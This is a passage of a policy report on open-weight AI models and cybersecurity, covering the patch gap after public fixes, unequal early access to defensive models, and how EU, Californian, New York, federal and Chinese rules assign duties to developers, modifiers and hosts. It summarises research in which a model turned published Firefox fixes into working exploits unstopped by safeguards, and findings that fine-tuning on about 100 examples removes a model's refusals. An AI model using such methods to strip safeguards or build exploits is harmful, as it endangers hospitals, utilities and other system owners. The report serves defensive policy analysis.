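Z.ai disputes that it released the model unprotected. It told the reporters Baptista and Chen that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the weights, and Anthropic's researchers found those easy to get past.

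### Was the release manageable?

A little over a month after the release, Lambert saw few signs of damage from GLM-5.3 and concluded that the warnings about Mythos had been wrong. If Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April, Lambert wrote on 6 October, the world would have been "more or less fine". Attacks would have increased, but this would have accelerated an existing trend. Lambert thought that events could test the prediction that open models would cripple the world's computer systems, and that it was on course to be proved wrong.

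The argument overlooks what happened between April and September. By the time GLM-5.3's weights were public, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months. If that work closed many of the most dangerous flaws, the calm that Lambert observed is what a successful adaptation buffer would produce, and it is weak evidence about the effects of a release in April, when nearly all the flaws were open. The calm would also be expected if the danger had never been great. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Glasswing, so nobody can be sure which explanation is right.

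A month is also a short time for criminals to change how they work. Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, had argued that even Z.ai's previous model could transform cybercrime. He writes that a capable agent on a private machine could help criminal groups with many tasks at once, and that most groups aren't held back by any single difficult task. One person could supervise a team of agents that break into a network and extend their access to it. If Saxe is right, the harm would appear as gradual growth in ordinary crime, so the lack of a spectacular attack in the first month would be weak evidence against it.

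On 30 October, after the surge in vulnerability disclosures, Lambert largely stood by the argument but conceded that "fine" had been too vague. Lambert had used the word to mean an expensive period in which the whole industry has to change how it maintains software. Lambert still thought some warnings were exaggerated, such as podcast host Rob Wiblin's statement that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in criminal hands, but gave more credit to people who had predicted instability.

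Much of the disagreement is therefore over what should count as a disaster. Lambert would count public infrastructure failing, but not technology companies having to work much harder, and thought in October that the trouble hadn't yet reached that point. Lambert saw the strain on emergency security teams as "the system working", but a small hospital that can't get one of those teams might disagree. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported its marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which weakens the claim that little had changed but not the claim that society can cope.

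### The patch gap

The October disclosures could be good news, because many of them meant that somebody had found a flaw and was fixing it. But attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw, then exploit it during the **patch gap**, the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' computers. Attacking people during this gap once took a lot of time and expertise, or access to a leading model.

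*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) gives further details of the experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's published fixes into attacks for about $1,000 each. The team, from Epoch AI, allowed up to 48 hours per release, and the fastest attack took 12. They meant the setup to resemble an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, although preparation and early tests brought the total cost above $100,000. The team presented the work as a security exercise, as a real attacker could have done, and no provider's safeguards stopped it.

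Ament and colleagues spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser, and its defences held against all of them. They caution that a better model or better instructions might succeed. In Firefox, the attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. The team reported this flaw to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it on 27 October, making later attacks of this kind harder.

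Before day 150, few attackers can turn a fix into an attack, so a slow organisation loses little by waiting to install it. Once the ability has spread, the organisation is exposed to each newly fixed flaw within about two days of the fix's publication. An organisation that takes 60 days to install fixes is exposed for at least 58 days each time, and one that takes 180 days is exposed for at least 178. If new fixes keep arriving, a slow organisation is permanently exposed.

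The more flaws the leaders' partners fix through programmes like Glasswing, the more hints they give attackers. Organisations that don't install the fixes may end up worse off than if nobody had found the flaws. The fixes are still worth making, because attackers might have found some of the flaws anyway, but the benefit goes to organisations that install them quickly.

Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly, but even that may be too slow when an attack takes less than two days to build. Secrecy will also protect users less over time, because AI is getting better at examining a finished program and working out what its makers changed. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can do this with Windows. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models will help attackers or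 defenders more overall.

### Who is left out of early access

Anthropic couldn't have given everyone Mythos Preview without giving it to attackers too, so someone had to choose who got access. Anthropic chose mostly large American technology and finance companies. Goldstein, writing within weeks of the announcement, called the programme responsible and necessary but expected it to reach only a tiny percentage of the world's vulnerable systems at first. He also expected American interests to come first and other countries to struggle to prepare.

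Early access matters less for users of widely used software. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a clinic in Kenya can install the same update as an American bank. But a chip factory or a regional water company may depend on specialised programs that no member of Glasswing uses, so nobody with the best model has a reason to examine them. Similarly, if the clinic's appointment software comes from a company with four employees and no early access, that company could first learn of a flaw when an attacker exploits it using GLM-5.3.

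Wider vetted access would help such suppliers, and Jyn reports that both programmes give security organisations free use. But suppliers also need people who can judge the findings, write fixes and test them. Jyn therefore advises companies and foundations to hire engineers mainly for that work and to measure how long users wait for a fix after a flaw is reported.

According to jyn, local governments and hospitals need money most because they are unlikely to get it elsewhere. An American executive order on the subject, EO 14409, is voluntary and provides no funding. Even those with money may have trouble hiring help, since some security companies were turning clients away by December. The cheapest protection for a small clinic is probably a supplier that installs updates automatically. The clinic would benefit from this default safeguard without needing access to Mythos.

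Bernardi and colleagues name other obstacles that more access wouldn't remove. Societies can be slow to act even on a danger they understand, as when measures to reduce smoking came decades after its harm was widely known. Governments also have to coordinate. The researchers suggest that national AI safety institutes test leading models together before release, so that each country learns early which abilities are coming. Countries outside Glasswing would then at least have a warning, even without access to the model.

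### Biology, where there is no patch to install

The avoid, defend and remedy scheme applies to both hacking and pathogens. In the table, the measures against hacking are examples from Bernardi and colleagues, and those against pathogens are from Toner, who says she is no expert in either field. The table sorts her measures by treating the first infections as the first harm.

| | Hacking | Pathogens |
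|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Agreements between countries to track and prosecute attackers | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other key materials |
| Defend | AI that finds and repairs flaws, and networks for sharing warnings | Vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens |
| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals, and drills for restarting a power grid | Early detection of outbreaks, stocks of protective equipment, and rapid production of treatments |

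A software company can copy a finished fix to millions of machines in a day at almost no cost, but a vaccine has to be tested in trials and manufactured, and then people have to agree to take it. In 150 days a government could buy more masks or tighten the rules for DNA suppliers, but it could hardly develop a universal flu vaccine. A leading model might speed up the research without shortening the trials much.

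Preparation for biological attacks therefore has to start from forecasts, well before a dangerous ability reaches open-weight models. Toner thought in 2025 that this part of the buffer had already begun, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. The time remaining is uncertain because the published measurements of the diffusion lag cover hacking and general ability, not help with pathogens.

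Biological defences protect more broadly than software fixes. A fix closes one flaw, while a stock of masks or a system for detecting outbreaks is useful against many pathogens, including natural ones, so governments can justify the expense even if they doubt that AI will help terrorists. The patch gap is also smaller, since buying masks doesn't show anyone how to make a pathogen.

Slow defenders remain a problem, though the risks they create differ. A hospital that neglects its software mostly endangers itself and the networks connected to it, but a DNA supplier that fills orders without checking them endangers everyone, because a person planning an attack can seek out that supplier. The leaders' head start gives governments time to close that gap, but no AI developer can make a supplier in another country check its orders.

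## Who carries the legal duties

A government can order a DNA supplier to check its customers, and it can put similar duties on those who build, modify or use AI models. It then has to decide which of these groups should carry them. The few leading developers employ the safety specialists and can test a model once for everyone, but they see little of how each customer uses it. Deployers control how a model is used, but there are many thousands of them, and few employ anyone who could test it.

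Cost is one reason to put the duty on developers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that by late 2023 more than 18,000 organisations used Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models. If a law made each of them spend $10,000 on a safety test, the total would be $180 million. One developer could test its base models far more thoroughly for a tenth of that, although its tests wouldn't cover each customer's changes.

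### Providers and deployers in the EU

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the products built on them. The provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under their own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

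If a model has "systemic risk", its provider must also test for large-scale dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models. A provider that publishes a model's weights under a free licence is exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk.

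A product such as a triage tool also has a provider, and the organisation that uses it at work is its deployer. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, credit decisions and the triage of emergency patients. Before selling a system for one of these uses, the provider has to manage its risks, document it and complete a formal assessment.

Article 26 gives the deployer of a high-risk system a shorter list of duties. The deployer has to follow the instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and watch how the system performs. If the system seems dangerous, the deployer has to stop using it and tell the provider. The deployer also has to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, so a receptionist who may switch the tool off but can't judge its ratings would not qualify.

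Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If a clinic buys a product made for triaging emergency patients, the supplier carries most of the legal duties. If the clinic instructs a general chatbot to do the triage, the clinic becomes the provider and must complete an assessment that none of its staff could carry out. The chatbot's supplier has to help unless it had clearly ruled out such uses. This puts a heavy duty on an organisation with little ability to meet it, but it also gives a clinic that knows the rule a strong reason to buy from a specialist.

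The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Commission's FAQ gives earlier dates for general-purpose models. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers therefore have to meet their duties well before most deployers do.

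### A firm that fine-tunes an open model

The Act doesn't specify when someone who changes a model becomes the provider of a new one. In guidelines from July, the European Commission (2025) said this happens when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative threshold, it used a change that takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

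Suppose a developer trained an open-weight model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and a firm fine-tunes it with 0.1 per cent of that, or 6 × 10²². The firm does not become the model's provider, because the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵, more than 300 times what it used. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵, about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is still far more than it used. If the firm sells a legal assistant built on the model, it is the provider of that product, but it has heavy duties only if the use is high-risk.

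Yet a firm can do a great deal of fine-tuning with 0.1 per cent of the computing used in the original training. Training computing grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the amount of data. If the original developer trained on 20 trillion tokens, the firm could therefore train every weight on 20 billion. Guo and colleagues needed only 100 examples to destroy most of a small model's refusals. The threshold is also a poor guide to gains in ability. Williams and colleagues cite research on improvements to finished models that require little computing, most of which raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computing would have. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1 per cent of the computing used in the original training.

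The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more computing in a larger model, so a fixed number would treat people who modify large models more harshly. It set the threshold high because it expects a change of this size to alter the systemic risk in ways the original provider couldn't have foreseen. It concedes that few modifications may qualify today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

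The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The underlying test is whether a change to the model is significant, so the Commission could argue that someone who strips a powerful model of its safeguards has become a provider, even if they used much less computing than the guidelines' threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. This is unlikely in practice because, according to the Commission's FAQ, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically above that threshold.

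### Thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer and must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year counts as large and must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

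FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that under both laws, revenue matters only for the additional duties of large developers. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Organisation | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic or OpenAI | All duties for models with systemic risk | All duties |
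| Z.ai | The same, if a model exceeds 10²⁵ operations or the Commission designates it | The lighter duties at most, because its 2025 revenue was $105 million |
| Harvey | Duties for its legal product, but none for the model below the one-third threshold | None, unless it uses 10²⁶ operations itself |
| A clinic with a triage tool | A deployer's duties if the use is high-risk, from December 2027 at the earliest | None |
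| A site where others upload models | Not the provider of those models | None as a host |

The American laws deliberately place the duties on the companies that have the expertise. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as relying on frontier companies to design their own precautions, because they hold much of the technical knowledge, while letting government bodies check what they report. California intends to go further, and in November the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

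These laws also define catastrophic risk by the deaths, injuries or damage from a single incident, so scattered errors at many clinics that share one model would not qualify, however large the total harm. FPF notes that a federal draft called the Great American AI Act leaves out the words "single incident".

### What computing thresholds miss

Lawmakers based the threshold on the computing power used in training because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. This threshold works only while dangerous models need more computing power than harmless ones.

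Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave reason to doubt this on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released during the year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That figure includes post-training, as a LessWrong discussion started by backslashN (2026) points out, so it is comparable to SB 53's threshold. Most of the year's Claude models were therefore apparently not frontier models in the law's sense.

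Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained one model above the threshold, and according to a reply in the same discussion, Kaplan's statement does not rule out that Mythos and Fable used more. The gap matters more for a company that catches up without crossing the threshold. Suppose a certain hacking ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today and the compute needed falls by three quarters each year. A year later, another developer needs only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so it can publish an equally dangerous model without any duty under SB 53. A fixed threshold is therefore least effective at regulating developers behind the frontier, whose models tend to be open.

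Lowering the threshold would help for a while, but it would also cover more small developers and harmless models. The EU's approach is more robust because it combines a lower threshold with the power to designate a capable model that falls below it, so a regulator can respond to test results. Somebody still has to run the tests, though, and the results for an open-weight model may come after its release.

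Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that developers base voluntary limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. Kaplan supports work on shared measures but points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning. A limit based on loss alone would be the same for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 because they share a base model, although GLM-5.3 is far better at building attacks.

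Revenue has a different weakness. It reflects what a company can afford but is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A start-up can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it earns anything. The state laws would still give it the lighter duties, but the draft Great American AI Act would exempt it entirely, because the draft covers only developers with revenue above $50 million.

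### Federal proposals and China's rules

Bullock (2026) recounts in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Trump administration began to take AI's security risks more seriously after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. The White House now has a voluntary framework for testing models before release, but it reportedly leaves out open-weight models. If so, the framework covers models that a developer could withdraw after release but not those that nobody can recall.

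The leading developers may be under more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's task force on AI has given these developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also say that a bill requiring approval before release would, in effect, formalise what the administration already does.

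That bill is one of three serious proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before an advanced model's release |
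| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, possible limits on the pace of development, and liability |

All three concentrate on the developers of advanced models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that one sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act said it focused on a "handful of companies". The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could help people harmed by a less careful deployer the most. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. If the five-person software shop's agent attacked a stranger's server, the stranger might be able to sue the model's developer, which could afford to pay damages.

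Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. Open-weight models trail the leading models by only months, so abilities that exist when the bill passes would probably be available for download long before its tests began.

China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI apply to anyone who offers a service to the public in mainland China, including a company that builds on another's model. They cover both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues note that they deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for unexpected behaviour. China therefore puts duties on many more companies than the American laws do, but for different purposes. Because the duties apply to services for the Chinese public, they also do little about what people abroad do with downloaded weights.

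### Should modifiers have duties of their own?

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford compare three ways of dealing with companies that modify other developers' models.

A government could regulate the modifiers directly. It could act against a dangerous modification even if the original developer did nothing, and honest firms would know what they had to do. Simple registration would at least show regulators who modifies powerful models. But many modifiers know too little about the original model to recognise the risks. If thousands of them had to write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its purpose), there might be too few experts to write or check them.

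The law could instead make the original developer responsible for modifications it can foresee. The developer would test whether fine-tuning makes the model dangerous, screen customers who want to fine-tune it, and leave a safety margin for capabilities they might add. OpenAI voluntarily did this kind of testing with gpt-oss. Many of the other measures are impractical once the weights are public. A company could also evade the rule by having a subsidiary fine-tune the model on data that the parent is not allowed to use.

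The remaining option is to rely on voluntary guidance and on tort law, which lets people sue those who harm them through carelessness. Courts can deal with dangers that no legislator foresaw, and a lawsuit burdens only firms accused of actual harm. But victims may struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model, and a firm with five employees can't pay for the damage a disaster causes.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance and duties on original developers first, with narrow duties on modifiers if harm continues. In their sketch, a modifier is covered only if the original model is already regulated and one of two further conditions holds:

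- The modifier intentionally or knowingly changed the safeguards in a significant way.
- It has other reasons to think the risk may have become unacceptable, such as a warning from the original developer or the use of a great deal of computing.

Covered modifiers would have to register and show either that the risk is still acceptable or that they have reduced it. This requirement fits the dangers better than the Commission's one-third rule, because it would cover somebody who removes refusals with 100 examples. People who publish models with refusals removed would mostly ignore the duty to register, but the authorities would have grounds to act against them.

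The word "knowingly" gives firms a reason not to test their models. A law firm that never tests its fine-tuned model doesn't know that the refusals have gone, so it stays outside the rule. A more careful competitor that finds the damage may have to register. Lawmakers could remove this incentive by requiring a short refusal test, supplied by the original developer, for every modified model that a company sells. A firm that found damage could often repair it with a few examples of refusals.

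### The case against wider duties

Compliance costs burden small firms most. Williams and colleagues expect some to leave the market or never enter it, and others to ignore the law because they can't afford to comply or don't expect anyone to check. A duty that thousands of companies ignore does little to protect people and puts the companies that obey it at a disadvantage. This is a good argument against requiring a full safety case from every modifier, but a much weaker one against requiring a refusal test that takes an afternoon.

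Placing legal duties on the original developers could deprive society of the benefits of open models. A company that is legally responsible for every modification may forbid modification or stop publishing weights. The size of this loss is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues cite a European study that estimated open science is worth €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU's economy, but they found few studies of open-weight models.

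Some critics worry about the leading developers' power. If only the largest companies can afford to comply, customers have fewer alternatives, and a duty to monitor modifications would give those companies more of their customers' data. Leading developers also try to shape the rules. In October, a draft federal bill leaked that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even have made it harder to stop a dangerous release. SB 53 limits the danger of concentration by exempting small developers, but this leaves their models largely unregulated.

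The hardest objection to answer is that a law may not reach foreign releases. The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever they are, but a fine does little to deter a developer with no business in Europe. Licences are no substitute for the law. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade.

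A foreign developer can also clearly exclude the EU from its release. Under the Commission's guidelines, a European company that still builds the model into a product sold in the EU becomes the model's provider. A small software company could therefore have to document a training process it never saw. The rule may discourage firms from using such models, but those that go ahead will rarely be able to comply.

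### Hosting sites and cloud providers

When a government cannot reach the developer, it can still regulate the companies that distribute or run the model. Many of the largest are American, including Hugging Face, Amazon and Microsoft, and they are far easier to find than thousands of modifiers. Williams and colleagues leave the duties of these companies to further research. The Commission's guidelines treat the developer who uploads a model, not the site that stores it, as the model's provider.

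In Europe, the Digital Services Act already requires hosting sites to let people report illegal content, and sites can become liable if they learn of such content and leave it up. These duties work best when the model itself is illegal. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, for example, contains an offence for AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. A model that simply doesn't refuse harmful requests is legal in most places, so a site has to rely on its own rules, which Hugging Face has applied unevenly.

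A law could require model-hosting sites to test modified versions of the most capable models automatically and to verify who uploads them. People would still share models that sites take down, but would-be criminals who can't strip a model's safeguards themselves would have to look harder for a copy already stripped of them. The law would also deter some security researchers with legitimate uses for these models, unless sites could vet them and give them access.

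Cloud companies that only rent out machines can see how much computing a customer uses, but often not what it is used for. A duty to report very large training runs could reveal a new frontier model, but it would miss the removal of safeguards, which can take very little computing.

Companies that run open-weight models for their customers can do much more, because they see the requests and answers. Requiring them by law to turn on basic filters and abuse monitoring by default would give the clinic back much of the protection that the original developer can't provide for downloaded weights. It could also cover a great deal of use, because hosts such as Fireworks handle so much traffic. Hosts would pass on the cost, and their filters would sometimes block defenders, as happened to Hugging Face during its investigation. The requirement also wouldn't cover someone who runs GLM-5.3 on a private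 machine to break into hospitals, and the law can do little about that person except prosecute them afterwards.
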